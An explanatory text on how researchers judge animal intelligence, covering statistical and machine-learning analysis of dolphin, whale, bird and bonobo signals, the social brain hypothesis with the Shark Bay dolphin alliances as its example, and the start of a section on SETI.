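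A much older experiment tested directly whether dolphins can tell each other something new. *Animal cognition and the evolution of human language* describes how researchers trained two dolphins to push a left or right paddle depending on a signal. Both got food only if one particular dolphin pushed before the other. The researchers then blocked their view of each other, so that the dolphin that saw the signal would have to let its partner know by sound which paddle to push. At first the dolphins seemed to succeed. But they failed completely when they swapped roles, and when the researchers changed which paddle went with which signal, they had to learn the task again from the beginning. They had learned by trial and error to respond to sounds their partner made, some of which it made even when alone.

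Two people who shared a language would have solved this by calling out "left". The dolphins may not have realised that their partner lacked the information, so their failure doesn't prove that they couldn't express it. But the failure is still better evidence against a dolphin language than a lack of conversation with humans is, because both parties were dolphins, could hear each other, and wanted the food.

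## Statistical and machine-learning analysis of animal signals

Playback experiments test a call or two at a time, on animals that happen to be near a speaker, whereas counting calls requires only recordings. A researcher who does not know what a call means can still find out how often animals use it, which calls tend to follow it, and whether either pattern could have arisen by chance. These methods are good at finding structure in signals, and machine learning has made them much faster, but they are less good at finding meaning.

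### Zipf's law and entropy

The American linguist George Zipf ranked words by how often people use them and found that the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. This regularity is Zipf's law. On a graph of the logarithm of each word's frequency against the logarithm of its rank, the words lie close to a straight line with a slope of −1. Zipf found this slope in most of the dozens of languages he plotted, according to Hanser, Doyle and colleagues in *Information Theory Applied to Animal Communication Systems* (2004).

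Suppose that an animal has four calls, and that a researcher records them 100, 50, 33 and 25 times.

| Call | Rank | Uses | Log of rank | Log of uses | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.48 |
| B | 2 | 50 | 0.30 | 1.70 | 0.24 |
| C | 3 | 33 | 0.48 | 1.52 | 0.16 |
| D | 4 | 25 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.12 |

From A to D, the log of the rank rises by 0.60 and the log of the uses falls by 0.60, so the slope is −1.

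Entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, measures how hard it is to guess which signal comes next. If p is a call's share of all calls, the formula is:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p), with the sum running over every call

The terms for the four calls are 0.51, 0.49, 0.42 and 0.37, which add up to 1.79 bits. If the animal used all four equally often, each share would be 0.25 and the entropy would be 2 bits. A bit is roughly one yes-or-no question, so it would then take two questions to identify a call. With the unequal shares, asking "Was it A?", then "Was it B?", then "Was it C?" takes only 1.80 questions on average, because the first answer often identifies the call.

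Researchers often call entropy "information", which is misleading. Entropy depends on how many signals an animal can choose from and how evenly it chooses them, and a meaningless signal counts as much as a warning.

Neither the slope nor this entropy depends on the order of the calls. To study order, researchers calculate how uncertain the next call is once they know the one before it. If an animal strictly alternates between two calls, the entropy is 1 bit, but the uncertainty about the next call is zero once the previous call is known. The calculation can also include the two or three preceding calls, but it then needs far more data, because 30 types of call can form 900 pairs and 27,000 triples.

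### The dispute over dolphin whistles

In 1999 Brenda McCowan, who later led the work with the humpback Twain, applied these tools to dolphins with Hanser and Doyle. In *Quantitative tools for comparing animal communication systems*, they sorted bottlenose dolphins' whistles into types and plotted how often the animals used each type. Hanser and colleagues give the slope of such a plot as −0.95 for adult dolphins, close to that of human languages, and no steeper than about −0.6 for one kind of call by adult squirrel monkeys. They also report slopes of −0.8 for infant dolphins, −1.1 for adolescents and −1.0 for adults, and compare this change with children's move from babbling to speech. The 1999 study was preliminary, and McCowan, Hanser and Doyle wanted larger samples before drawing conclusions about the order of whistles.

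Suzuki, Buck and Tyack (2005), in *The use of Zipf's law in animal communication analysis*, objected that random processes can produce the same slope. Dice are one example, which Hanser and colleagues had mentioned themselves. If someone throws one die 1,296 times, two dice 1,296 times, and so on up to four dice, and treats each ordered result, such as 5 or 2-6-1, as a "call", the frequencies of the calls follow about the same slope.

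| Dice thrown | Different results | Average uses of each | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 216 | 1 to 6 |
| 2 | 36 | 36 | 7 to 42 |
| 3 | 216 | 6 | 43 to 258 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 1 | 259 to 1,554 |

Each row has six times as many results as the row above, and each result is one-sixth as common. The points therefore go down in steps along a line with a slope close to −1, even though dice rolls are not communication.

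McCowan's group replied the same year with *The appropriate use of Zipf's law in animal communication studies*. A year earlier, Hanser and colleagues had presented the slope as a first estimate of how complex a signalling system might be, which researchers should follow up by studying the order of signals. The dice do not undermine that limited use. But Hanser and colleagues also took the dolphins' slope of −0.95 as a sign of further complexity, and the dice show that it need not be one. According to *Unzipping Zipf's law*, such a distribution can be derived in many ways. The paper's own explanation for human words relies on grammar and meaning, which cannot produce the pattern in dice.

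Zipf's law is somewhat better at ruling out language than at identifying it. A slope near 0 means that animals use all their calls about equally often, and a very steep slope means that they mostly repeat a few. Either result counts against the idea that they use those calls as people use words, but only if researchers have counted the right units. Hanser and colleagues note that a plot of the dots and dashes of Morse code has a slope of only about −0.3, although the code can carry any English sentence. Neither a good fit nor a poor one is therefore reliable evidence of whether dolphins have language.

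Too few recordings also make a signal system look more complex than it is. *Shannon entropy as a robust estimator of Zipf's Law* warns that different ways of calculating the slope of a Zipf plot can give misleading results with real data, and recommends using entropy instead. Researchers have drawn Zipf plots for mouse pups and for the chemical signals of cotton plants, so having a repertoire that can be plotted is not a sign of intelligence.

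### Humpback song and birdsong

A more recent study with stricter controls, *Whale song shows language-like statistical structure* (Arnon, Kirby and colleagues, 2025), analysed eight years of humpback song from a single population. The recordings, made near New Caledonia, total more than 30 hours, according to National Geographic's *What the science of baby-speak can tell us about whale songs*. Only male humpbacks sing. Most males in a population sing the same song, which changes gradually and is sometimes replaced by a song from a neighbouring population.

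Nobody knows which stretches of a song count as units for a whale, so the team borrowed a method that babies use to find words in continuous speech. In the phrase "pretty baby", "pre" is often followed by "ty", but many syllables can follow "ty", and this drop in predictability marks the end of a word. The team calculated how likely each sound was to follow the one before, and cut the song wherever that probability fell to less than half of its previous value, for example from 0.95 to 0.45. They made an average of 1,562 cuts in each year's recordings.

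The resulting segments followed Zipf's law closely, with an R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit. The team ran two controls to check that the method had not created the pattern.

- They shuffled the sounds within each song 1,000 times and cut the songs up again. This kept the number of each sound but destroyed the order.
- They kept the order and the lengths of the segments but shifted all the cuts along by a random number of sounds, again 1,000 times.

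The real segments fitted the law far better than either set of controls, and the fit held when the team made the rule for cutting segments stricter or looser. Frequent segments tended to be short, as frequent words are in human languages.

These controls largely answer the objection about dice, because they show that the pattern depends on the order in which whales sing their sounds. They do not establish that the segments are words. Arnon and colleagues do not claim that whale song has meaning, and they note that music has the same statistics. They also leave open whether the whales notice these segments.

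Scientific American's *Birdsong follows a fundamental law of human language* reports that the same team later applied the method to a few hundred samples of birdsong and again found a close match to Zipf's law. Arnon's group thinks such patterns arise because each generation has to learn the sequence from the last, and easily learned patterns survive. This idea fits an experiment in which researchers taught young zebra finches songs with shuffled syllables. Youngblood's *Zebra finches transform manipulated songs with shuffled syllables to exhibit linguistic laws* (2026) found that the birds changed the songs in ways that made them follow several statistical laws of language. Explanations that don't involve learning from others are also possible. Either way, since small songbirds follow these laws too, finding them in a dolphin's whistles would tell us little about how intelligent dolphins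 are.

### Combinations of bonobo calls

Frequency counts do not measure meaning. *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos* (Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend, 2025) tried to estimate the meaning of bonobo calls from the circumstances in which the apes made them. It used 400 hours of recordings that Mélissa Berthet made in the Kokolopori reserve in the Democratic Republic of Congo (Zimmer, The New York Times, 2025). The analysis used methods from distributional semantics, a branch of linguistics that infers a word's meaning from its surroundings. For instance, a program can detect without a dictionary that "nurse" and "doctor" are related, because they appear in similar sentences. For bonobos, what the apes were doing when they called takes the place of the surrounding words.

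Berthet and colleagues tested whether the meaning of a pair of bonobo calls depends on the meanings of its parts. *Bonobo vocal communication and the evolution of compositionality* (Berthet, 2025) describes two ways this can happen. Linguists call a combination trivial when the meanings simply add up, so a "blond dancer" is both blond and a dancer. They call it non-trivial when one part changes the meaning of the other, so a "bad dancer" need not be a bad person. Earlier studies had suggested that animals lack non-trivial combinations, but Berthet and colleagues found them in bonobos.

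The method is much faster than playback, but it shows only when apes produce a pair of calls, not whether listeners work out the meaning of the pair from its parts. Earlier experiments with chimpanzees did test listeners. Zimmer describes how chimpanzees that heard a recording of an "alarm-huu" or a "waa-bark" alone glanced towards the sound for only a few seconds. Some that heard the two together leapt into a tree, which is a typical response to a snake. A similar experiment with bonobos would be a good test of the 2025 result.

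Some scientists doubt that these combinations are special. Scientific American's *Bonobos' Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language* quotes one who would expect to find them even in bacteria. If bacteria do use them, the combinations are not a sign of a mind. Simon Townsend, one of the bonobo researchers, agrees that they may be more widespread than assumed, but doubts that they are extensive outside primates. Klinedinst's rival explanations for combinations in birds and primates apply here too. In a review of the field by 43 scientists from biology, linguistics and computing, Kershenbaum and colleagues (2016) reported little agreement on how to define or analyse sequences of animal sounds.

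### Sperm whale codas

Sperm whales exchange codas, short patterned sequences of clicks, when they socialise and between deep dives. Biologists had sorted the codas of one Caribbean clan into 21 types by the number and timing of the clicks. Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, re-examined 8,719 of this clan's codas, recorded off Dominica between 2005 and 2018 from at least 60 whales. They describe each coda by four features.

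- Rhythm is the relative spacing of the clicks, whatever the speed. There are 18 rhythms.
- Tempo is the total duration of the coda, which clusters around five values.
- Rubato is a small, gradual change in duration from one coda to the next.
- Ornamentation is an extra click at the end, which appears in about 4% of codas.

The team tested whether rubato was random or followed a pattern. Successive codas from one whale differed in duration by 0.05 seconds on average, compared with 0.08 seconds for random pairs of the same type. When two whales' codas overlapped, their durations differed by 0.099 seconds, compared with 0.129 seconds for pairs of the same type that did not overlap. Random reshuffling of the data almost never produced such close matches, which is good evidence that the whales adjust their timing to each other. Ornaments were more common at the beginning and end of a whale's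 run of codas. The other whale was more likely to join in, pause or stop after a coda with an ornament.

Sharma and colleagues found at least 143 combinations of these features that whales often use, and call the system a "sperm whale phonetic alphabet". Entropy gives a rough idea of how much more information a coda could carry under this system. If whales used the 21 old types equally often, each coda would carry log₂(21), or about 4.4 bits. The 18 rhythms, 5 tempos, 2 options for ornaments and 3 for rubato (longer, shorter or unchanged) allow 540 combinations, or about 9.1 bits if whales used them all equally often. But whales don't use all 540, and 143 used equally often would give about 7.2 bits. The true figure is lower still, because whales use some combinations far more than others.

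More kinds of coda do not necessarily mean more messages. Duet singers stretch and shorten notes to match each other without changing the words, and rubato could similarly help whales keep together without changing what a coda means. The study did not test meaning and included no playback experiments. Its "context" refers to the neighbouring codas, so the study does not connect codas with behaviour such as feeding or diving.

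Other researchers have compared codas with vowels. People make different vowels by moving the tongue and lips, which changes the formants, the frequency bands that the vocal tract strengthens. In *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025) found similar patterns in the sound of the clicks, and others like diphthongs, the gliding vowels in words such as "loud". A-codas have one formant and i-codas have two. In *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026) then argued that these codas also behave like vowels. Their sample was 3,948 codas from 15 females and young whales, according to Particle.news' *Peer-Reviewed Study Detects Human-Like Vowel Patterns in Sperm Whale Clicks*.

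The 2026 study reports that a-codas are generally longer than i-codas, and that i-codas have short and long forms, as vowels do in many languages. When the first or last click of a coda differs in quality from the rest, it often matches the neighbouring coda. This resembles coarticulation, in which speakers begin to shape their mouths for the next sound before finishing the current one. The study also found that a coda's quality is related to its traditional type, and that each whale has its own baseline coda length.

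The comparison with phonetics is weaker than these parallels suggest, because a vowel or consonant belongs to a language's sound system only if it can distinguish one word from another. English speakers release a puff of air after the "p" in "pin" but not after the "p" in "spin". Instruments can easily measure this difference, but it never distinguishes two English words on its own, as it does for some pairs of words in Hindi. To show that a-codas and i-codas work like vowels, researchers would need to find that whales respond differently to an a-coda and an i-coda that are otherwise identical. Some of the differences may also have a simpler explanation, because the recorded sound of a click changes with the whale's angle to the microphone.

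Sinha and Chavan (2026), in *Rhythm of the Deep*, studied the sound of the clicks and the order of codas. They used eight kinds of audio model, trained on other sounds, to group 1,952 codas from 63 recordings into 32 forms. Knowing the previous coda reduced uncertainty about the next one by 2.62 bits. Knowing the one before that reduced it by a further 0.18 bits, and a third preceding coda added almost nothing.

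Differences between recordings can make the second coda back useful for predicting the next one, even if no grammar-like rule spans three codas. Suppose that whales alternate between forms A and B in one recording and keep repeating A in another. After an A, a listener can't tell what comes next without knowing which recording it is, and the coda before the A reveals that. Yet within each recording, the next coda depends only on the previous one. When Sinha and Chavan allowed for such local habits, they no longer found any dependence beyond neighbouring codas. The improvement in prediction was also uncertain for sources absent from the models' training data. They conclude that they have not established a general higher-order rule, so claims about syntax in codas go beyond this evidence.

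### Models trained on dolphin sounds

In most of these studies, people first choose what to count. Self-supervised learning, a kind of machine learning, leaves more of that choice to a program, which trains on raw recordings by predicting one part of the sound from another.

Google announced the DolphinGemma model in April 2025 with Georgia Tech and Denise Herzing's Wild Dolphin Project. The model converts the project's recordings into a string of short codes and predicts which code is likely to come next, much as a chatbot predicts the next piece of a word. It can therefore generate dolphin-like sounds, but it has no information about what the real or generated sounds mean.

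Dolph2Vec (Semenzin, Mustun and colleagues, 2026) also learns to predict sounds, but from the sounds around them. It learned its own set of codes from about 100 hours of dolphin recordings by picking the right code for a stretch of sound from among wrong ones. The team then froze the model and trained a simple classifier on its output to sort whistles into six types that human experts had labelled. The classifier was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 76.3% for the best rival model and 16.7% for guessing. On the harder task of finding whistles in continuous recordings, Dolph2Vec did no better than its closest rival. All the models tended to confuse the signature whistles of two dolphins, Yosefa and Nana, which sound alike.

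The same team has since released its recordings as a public dataset, which Mustun, Semenzin and colleagues (2026) describe in *OpenWhistle*. The recordings are of five dolphins at Dolphin Reef in Eilat, Israel, where the animals can swim out to the open sea. They cover 114 hours between 2019 and 2024, with a gap in 2022. The often-quoted total of 180,000 whistles is an estimate based on the length of the recordings and the average length of a whistle. Experts have sorted 8,354 whistles from a five-month period into seven types of signature whistle and three of non-signature whistle.

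| Task | What the model has to predict | Best score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Which of the ten types an isolated whistle belongs to | 64.7 | 10.0 |
| Detection | Which types, if any, occur in half a second of recording | 79.6 | 7.8 |

The scores run from 0 to 100 and give each type of whistle equal weight, however rare it is. The classification score is lower than Dolph2Vec's partly because there are ten types instead of six, and one of them has only four whistles in the test set. The new test is also fairer because no recording session is used for both training and testing, so a model can't score well by recognising the background noise of a particular day.

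Signature whistles make up 91% of the labelled set, which leaves 730 others for anyone looking for messages beyond identity. All the dolphins also come from a single group, so the models may have learned habits particular to those five animals.

*Interpreting Dolphin Vocal Sequences via Multiple Sequence Alignment* (Kohlsdorf, Herzing and Starner, 2026) compares whole sequences of dolphin sounds instead of predicting sounds. It lines them up the way biologists line up DNA from different species, by inserting gaps until matching stretches fall in the same columns. If one dolphin produces sounds A-B-C and another A-C, a gap (A-_-C) shows that the two sequences share A and C. Dolphin sounds never match exactly, so the program scores how similar each pair of sounds is.

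The team applied this method to 58 recordings of aggressive encounters between adult dolphins and 96 of young dolphins play-fighting. It revealed repeated patterns in aggression, such as burst pulses (rapid series of clicks) that dolphins produce in time with each other. The team knew these sounds were aggressive only because people had watched the accompanying videos. They expected adults to have more uniform calls than juveniles, but the adult recordings came mainly from two sessions in 2021, while the juvenile ones came from six sessions over four years. A difference in uniformity could therefore come from recording fewer adults on fewer days.

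### Why prediction is not translation

A model could predict a dolphin's next whistle perfectly without showing what any whistle means, just as a person who has attended hundreds of Latin church services may know which phrase comes next without understanding it. Recordings show how sounds relate to other sounds, but translation requires relating sounds to things such as sharks, fish or the dolphin's mother.

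The best reason to hope that programs could translate animal signals is that they have learned to translate between two human languages without a dictionary or any translated text, by matching the patterns in which words occur. But this works because the speakers of both languages talk about much the same things, and because the programs train on enormous amounts of text. Dolphins' concerns overlap much less with ours, and the data are scarce. If a person speaks 15,000 words a day, 180,000 whistles are only as many as the words that person speaks in 12 days.

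The models can still help researchers find meaning by doing the tedious work of searching recordings. A program that could find every NSWA, the possible alarm whistle from Sarasota, in thousands of hours of sound would let researchers compare the whistle's use with video or shark sightings. Mustun and colleagues warn that high scores on their tests are not evidence that a model has learned what a whistle means or does. They say that before anyone can test a model on meaning, it will need information about the dolphins' behaviour and social setting, and they plan to explore combining the sound with video from the reef.

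## Social life as evidence of intelligence

Field biologists can learn about a dolphin's mind without decoding its whistles, by recording whom it travels with, whom it fights and who helps it. *Testing relationship recognition in wild jackdaws (Corvus monedula)* explains why social life may require intelligence. An animal that recognises its companions and remembers how they behaved can predict what they will do next. If it also knows how they get on with each other, it can avoid picking a fight with one whose ally is nearby.

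The number of relationships in a group grows quickly with its size. An animal with n companions has n relationships of its own, and its companions have n × (n − 1) / 2 among themselves. Five companions make 15 relationships in all, and twenty make 210. A larger group takes more mental effort only if the animal keeps track of these relationships, and a herring in a shoal of thousands probably doesn't know one neighbour from another. Social complexity is the number, variety and changeability of the relationships an animal must keep track of, and group size is a rough measure of it.

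### Larger brains and richer signals

The anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed the social brain hypothesis, which holds that primates evolved large brains to cope with complex social lives. In 1992 he compared primate species by their neocortex ratio, the size of the neocortex (the main part of the cortex) divided by the size of the rest of the brain. Species that lived in larger groups had higher ratios, while the share of fruit in their diet made no difference, according to *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*. Supporters add that brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so a large brain must bring some benefit. Better foraging seems an unlikely one, because squirrels make similar foraging decisions with much smaller brains.

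In 2012 Todd Freeberg, Dunbar and Terry Ord argued for a related hypothesis, that animals with more complex societies need more complex communication. *Dominance style is a key predictor of vocal use and evolution* predicts on this basis that tolerant species should need more signals than despotic ones. Rank settles most encounters in advance in a despotic species, but the outcome is less certain in a tolerant one. *Higher social tolerance is associated with more complex facial behavior in macaques* reports a result consistent with this prediction.

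*Coevolution of social and communicative complexity in lemurs* found that lemur species living in larger groups had more calls, more visual signals and more sources of scent. The numbers of calls and visual signals were unrelated to brain size. A large repertoire may therefore indicate a busy social life without indicating a large brain.

### The alliances of Shark Bay

Male bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia, cooperate to get access to females, and they do it on three levels.

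| Alliance | Members | What they do together |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | Two or three males | Herd one female, often aggressively, for hours to weeks |
| Second-order | 4 to 14 males | Steal females from rival alliances and defend their own |
| Third-order | Two or more second-order alliances | Help each other in fights over females |

The second-order alliance is a male's main social unit and can last for decades. Its members are mostly unrelated males of similar age who spent time together when young, so they are not simply helping their brothers. *Multi-level societies* describes them as constantly splitting up and meeting again, so a male who needs help has to deal with whichever allies are nearby.

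Connor, Krützen and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic intergroup alliances increase access to a contested resource*, tested whether these bonds pay off. From 2001 to 2006 they surveyed the dolphins by boat between June and December, and noted which animals were together in the first five minutes of each encounter. A dolphin belonged to a group if it was within 10 metres of any other member. They then measured the bond between each pair of males with the simple ratio index:

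index = surveys that found both males together / surveys that found at least one of them

Suppose surveys found two males together 30 times, the first without the second 10 times, and the second without the first 20 times. Their index is 30 / 60, or 0.5. A pair never seen together scores 0, and a pair always seen together scores 1.

The team left out feeding groups, because dolphins may gather at the same fish without caring for each other's company. They also left out surveys in which males were herding a female, because otherwise the measure of a male's bonds would have included some of the success it was supposed to predict.

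The study concentrated on 121 male dolphins, who belonged to 12 second-order alliances and five trios left over from larger ones. All 121 were connected, directly or through others, in the largest alliance network known outside humans. Each male spent time with 22 of the others on average, and one with 50. Males had only about 13 second- and third-order allies each, so many of their companions were not allies. Connor and colleagues suggest that such acquaintances are useful when a male needs new partners, for example after a death. Chimpanzees also switch allies within their own community, but males from different communities are always hostile.

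Males with stronger bonds inside their second-order alliance spent a larger share of their days with a female and kept a single female for longer. Alliance size did not significantly affect either result. Bonds outside the alliance did not predict how often a male had a female, but they did predict the length of his longest stay with one. The male with the strongest outside bonds would keep a female an estimated 1.9 times as long as a male with none (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1).

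These are correlations, so they can't establish that outside bonds caused the success. A strong, healthy male might both attract allies and be better at keeping a female, which would produce the same pattern even if his allies did little for him.

A simple rule that takes little thought, such as "stay with the males you grew up with", would account for much of the second level of alliance, but not for changes of allegiance. *Inter-group alliance dynamics in Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphins (Tursiops aduncus)* found that third-order alliances shift over time and depend on friendly contact between their members. When researchers played signature whistles, males treated the members of their second-order alliance as a team, however strong or weak their bond with each one. A dolphin that only liked its most frequent companions would not do that. Connor and colleagues argue that alliances are mentally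 demanding because a male can choose among allies and a bad choice may leave him with fewer offspring.

Primates maintain their bonds largely by grooming, which requires two animals to be in the same place. Dolphins stroke each other, but their allies are often out of reach. *Linking social complexity and vocal complexity* notes that in many species calls help group members stay together when they can't see each other. Chereskin and colleagues reported in 2022 that allied male dolphins in Shark Bay exchange calls to "bond at a distance". These exchanges were more common within second-order alliances than between third-order allies. If their purpose is bonding, it may matter mostly that the ally answered, and a perfect translation might contain very little.

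### Sponges, tail slaps and lessons in fishing

Living together for years also lets animals learn from each other. Biologists use "culture" to mean behaviour that spreads this way rather than through genes. Some Shark Bay dolphins carry a sea sponge on the snout while they search the seabed for fish, and their calves often grow up to do the same. That alone isn't evidence of learning, because a calf shares its mother's genes and grows up in her part of the bay.

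In 2019 Wild and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with network-based diffusion analysis, which tests whether a habit spreads along the links between animals. They included genetic relatedness and shared habitat as rival explanations, and still concluded that calves learn sponge carrying from their mothers.

In the early 1980s, observers in the Gulf of Maine saw a single humpback whale slap the water with its tail before blowing bubbles around its prey. Over the next three decades, the slap spread to hundreds of humpbacks that spent their summers there, according to Sierra Club's *Whales Like Us*. That is probably too many for all of them to be descendants of one whale, so some must have learned the slap from whales outside their family or invented it themselves.

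An animal can learn by watching another that takes no notice of it, but teaching requires more of the animal being watched. In 1992 Caro and Hauser proposed a definition of teaching, with three conditions, that researchers could apply to animals.

1. The teacher changes its behaviour only in the presence of a naive observer.
2. The change costs the teacher something, or at least brings it no immediate benefit.
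3. The observer learns something sooner or better than it otherwise would.

In *Evidence of teaching in atlantic spotted dolphins (Stenella frontalis)*, Bender, Herzing and Bjorklund (2008) looked for teaching in underwater video from the Bahamas. These dolphins use echolocation to find fish hidden in the sand, then dig them out with their snouts, chase them and eat them. The team timed the chases of nine mothers with calves aged three or under. Chases lasted 22.2 seconds on average with the calf present and 2.7 seconds without it, and all nine mothers took longer with their calves. Mothers also turned their bodies towards the fish more often when the calf was present (1.26 times per chase, compared with 0.28), perhaps to point it out. Some let the fish go and dug it up again.

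The results come close to meeting the first two conditions. The team had film of three of the mothers chasing fish with other juveniles or adults present, and those chases were nearly as short as solitary ones. The mother did not eat the fish in 5 of the 14 chases with calves, and the calf is known to have eaten it in three of those 5. The calves were still nursing, so the mothers gave up food that they could have turned into milk.

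Bender and colleagues think the calves were not merely distracting their mothers, because three mothers made quick catches during the same encounters when their calves were nearby but not watching. It is harder to rule out that the chases lasted longer because the mothers let their calves join in, since a clumsy beginner could prolong a chase whatever the mother intended. The sample is also small, and five of the nine mothers were filmed in only one chase with a calf.

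The study did not measure the third condition, whether the calves became better at fishing. A 2012 dissertation from the same university, *Social play as a tool for developing social-cognitive skills*, found that the calves responded to their mothers' cues and took this as support for true teaching. But a calf could look where its mother points without learning to fish any sooner.

The larger dispute is about what counts as teaching. Michael Tomasello and others hold that a true teacher must understand that the pupil lacks some knowledge. Caro and Hauser's definition does not require this, so cats and meerkats that bring live prey to their young may qualify. Bender and colleagues accept that nobody has shown that dolphins have this understanding. They have good evidence that mothers adjust to the presence of a calf, but weak evidence that the mothers think about what the calf knows.

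### Diet as a rival explanation

Alex DeCasien, then a doctoral student at New York University, began to doubt the social brain hypothesis when she compared two earlier studies of primates. One had found the largest brains in monogamous species, the other in species where several males and several females live and mate in one group. Researchers had presented both results as support for the hypothesis. If opposite findings can both support it, the hypothesis is too vague about which societies are complex.

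DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, repeated the comparison with more than 140 species. Earlier studies had used 43 at most, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *What really made primate brains so big*. DeCasien's team found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, after allowing for body size and for how closely the species were related. Neither group size nor mating system explained the differences.

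Dunbar replied in an NPR report (2017) that the study should have looked more closely at the neocortex, the part of the brain his own evidence concerns. This objection is reasonable, but it narrows the hypothesis, which no longer explains the size of the whole brain. Dunbar and Shultz (2017) reviewed the rival proposals in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* and acknowledged that each has some supporting evidence.

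Diet could matter for two reasons. Fruit ripens in scattered places at different times and often has to be peeled or cracked, so eating it may take more memory and skill than eating leaves. Fruit also supplies more energy, which may help sustain a large brain. If the second reason is the main one, a fruit diet explains how some primates could sustain large brains but not how those brains benefited them, and the benefit could still have been social. DeCasien herself told NPR that diet, social structure and cognitive abilities had probably evolved together.

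### Social skill and general problem-solving

Spotted hyenas fit the social intelligence hypothesis well, since they live in larger groups than other hyena species and have larger brains. But Kay Holekamp, a zoologist who studies them, warned in *Questioning the social intelligence hypothesis* (Holekamp, 2007) that some data did not match its predictions. In a later lecture, Holekamp (2017) said the hypothesis cannot explain why whole groups of animals, such as primates and carnivores, differ in brain size relative to body size, or why species that are good at social problems are also good at nonsocial ones.

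Keeping track of allies should improve an animal's social skills, but it isn't obvious why it should help with nonsocial problems such as opening a box. When biologists offered baited puzzle boxes to 39 species of carnivore in North American zoos, species with larger brains for their body size opened them more often, but social complexity did not predict success. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* reports that species from larger groups did better only on the social tests. Even the link with social skills is unreliable. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* found that macaques with relaxed and strict hierarchies understood other minds about equally well.

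Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and alliances are only one kind of environment. Dolphins have also done well in others. For example, a dolphin named Ake could follow new sequences of gestures.

### Brains and societies in 46 species of whale and dolphin

Fox, Muthukrishna and Shultz (2017), in *The social and cultural roots of whale and dolphin brains*, tested the social brain hypothesis on 46 species. They found that brains were largest in species that live in mid-sized groups, smaller in species that gather in pods of dozens to hundreds, and smallest in species that mostly live alone or in small groups. They think animals in mid-sized groups can know each other as individuals and meet regularly.

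The curve is better supported than the comparison between types of group. Species in mid-sized groups had brains about 35% heavier than mostly solitary species of the same body size, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% lighter to 90% heavier. The result also depends on the measure used, since types of group did not differ significantly in EQ.

Fox and colleagues also searched the literature for eight kinds of social behaviour, including alliances, group hunting, care of others' calves and complex calls. They gave each species up to three points for each kind, then adjusted the scores because better-studied species have more reported behaviours. Larger-brained species had higher scores, but they also ate a wider range of prey, so diet is a possible explanation for large brains in whales and dolphins as well as in primates.

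Fox and colleagues conclude that the demands of managing social relationships largely drove the growth of these brains. Robert Barton cautioned in Scientific American against inferring causes from such correlations. The data also fit the reverse order, in which large brains came first and made complicated societies possible.

### Octopuses and social insects

The octopus is the clearest case of an animal that solves problems without a social life. Barton and Barrett note that octopuses and their relatives have large, elaborate nervous systems, behave flexibly and use tools, yet are mainly solitary and short-lived. Within this group, brain size is unrelated to how social a species is. An octopus has no allies to remember and seldom has a parent to learn from, so its intelligence did not come from managing relationships in a group.

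A honeybee colony contains tens of thousands of workers that divide up nursing, building, guarding and foraging, yet each has at most about a million neurons. *The complex, graded vocal repertoire of the social Rüppell's vulture* cites insects as a reason not to apply the social brain hypothesis widely, because they achieve complex behaviour with relatively few neurons.

Defenders of the hypothesis can reasonably reply that bees are no counterexample, because the hypothesis is about relationships between individuals. A colony can be complicated even though each bee's social life is simple, since a worker can respond to the smell of the colony or the state of the comb without knowing any of its sisters individually. This means that field observers can't conclude from a complex society that its members are clever until they know what each one has to keep track of.

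### Reading a mind from its society

Social behaviour is most informative about intelligence when animals treat particular individuals differently, change those relationships and take account of the relationships between others. An animal that does all this must recognise individuals and remember past events, and probably predicts what others will do. The male dolphins of Shark Bay do most of this, and playback experiments make it less likely that observers have imagined it. This is evidence of social intelligence, and other tests are needed to show whether the same animals can plan, reason about objects or learn new codes.

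A simple society reveals much less about a species' intelligence than a complex one does. Connor, Cioffi and colleagues (2017), in *Male alliance behaviour and mating access varies with habitat*, note that some populations of bottlenose dolphins form no male alliances and others only simple pairs. Bottlenose dolphins include more than one species, so their abilities may differ somewhat, but much of the variation could come from how many rivals and females live nearby. A biologist who had watched only a population without alliances would have missed what these animals can do. Observers would make a worse mistake with a solitary species, because even a highly intelligent animal would have no relationships in which to show its ability.

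Researchers could miss a society because they can't see it. They recognized the third level of alliance among male dolphins in Shark Bay only after decades of work, even though they could approach the dolphins by boat and tell more than 200 males apart. A species that lives in deep water, or whose members look alike to us, could keep track of just as many allies without anyone recording it.

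## Recognising intelligence on other planets

Astronomers looking for minds on other planets have heard nothing so far, and they can't watch their subjects the way biologists watch the animals they study.

### Dolphins at Green Bank

In 1960 the American astronomer Frank Drake used a radio telescope at Green Bank, West Virginia, to listen to two nearby stars. It was one of the first scientific searches for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). The telescope picked up a signal, but it came from a high-flying plane. In November 1961 ten scientists met at Green Bank to discuss how to continue. They included Drake, the astronomer Carl Sagan, the chemist Melvin Calvin and John Lilly, who was trying to talk to dolphins.

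Wenz's *The Order of the Dolphin* describes how Lilly enthralled the others by telling them that dolphins' brains were larger than ours and as densely packed with neurons, and that recordings of dolphins sounded like human speech when he slowed them down. The group named itself the Order of the Dolphin. Drake later called Lilly's work poor science. He suspected that Lilly had searched many hours of tape for the few moments that sounded human.

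Drake had organised the meeting around an equation for N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

His daughter, the journalist Nadia Drake (2014), in *How My Dad's Equation Sparked the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, gives the terms.

- R* is the number of suitable stars that form in the galaxy each year.
- fp is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
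- ne is the number of planets per star that could support life.
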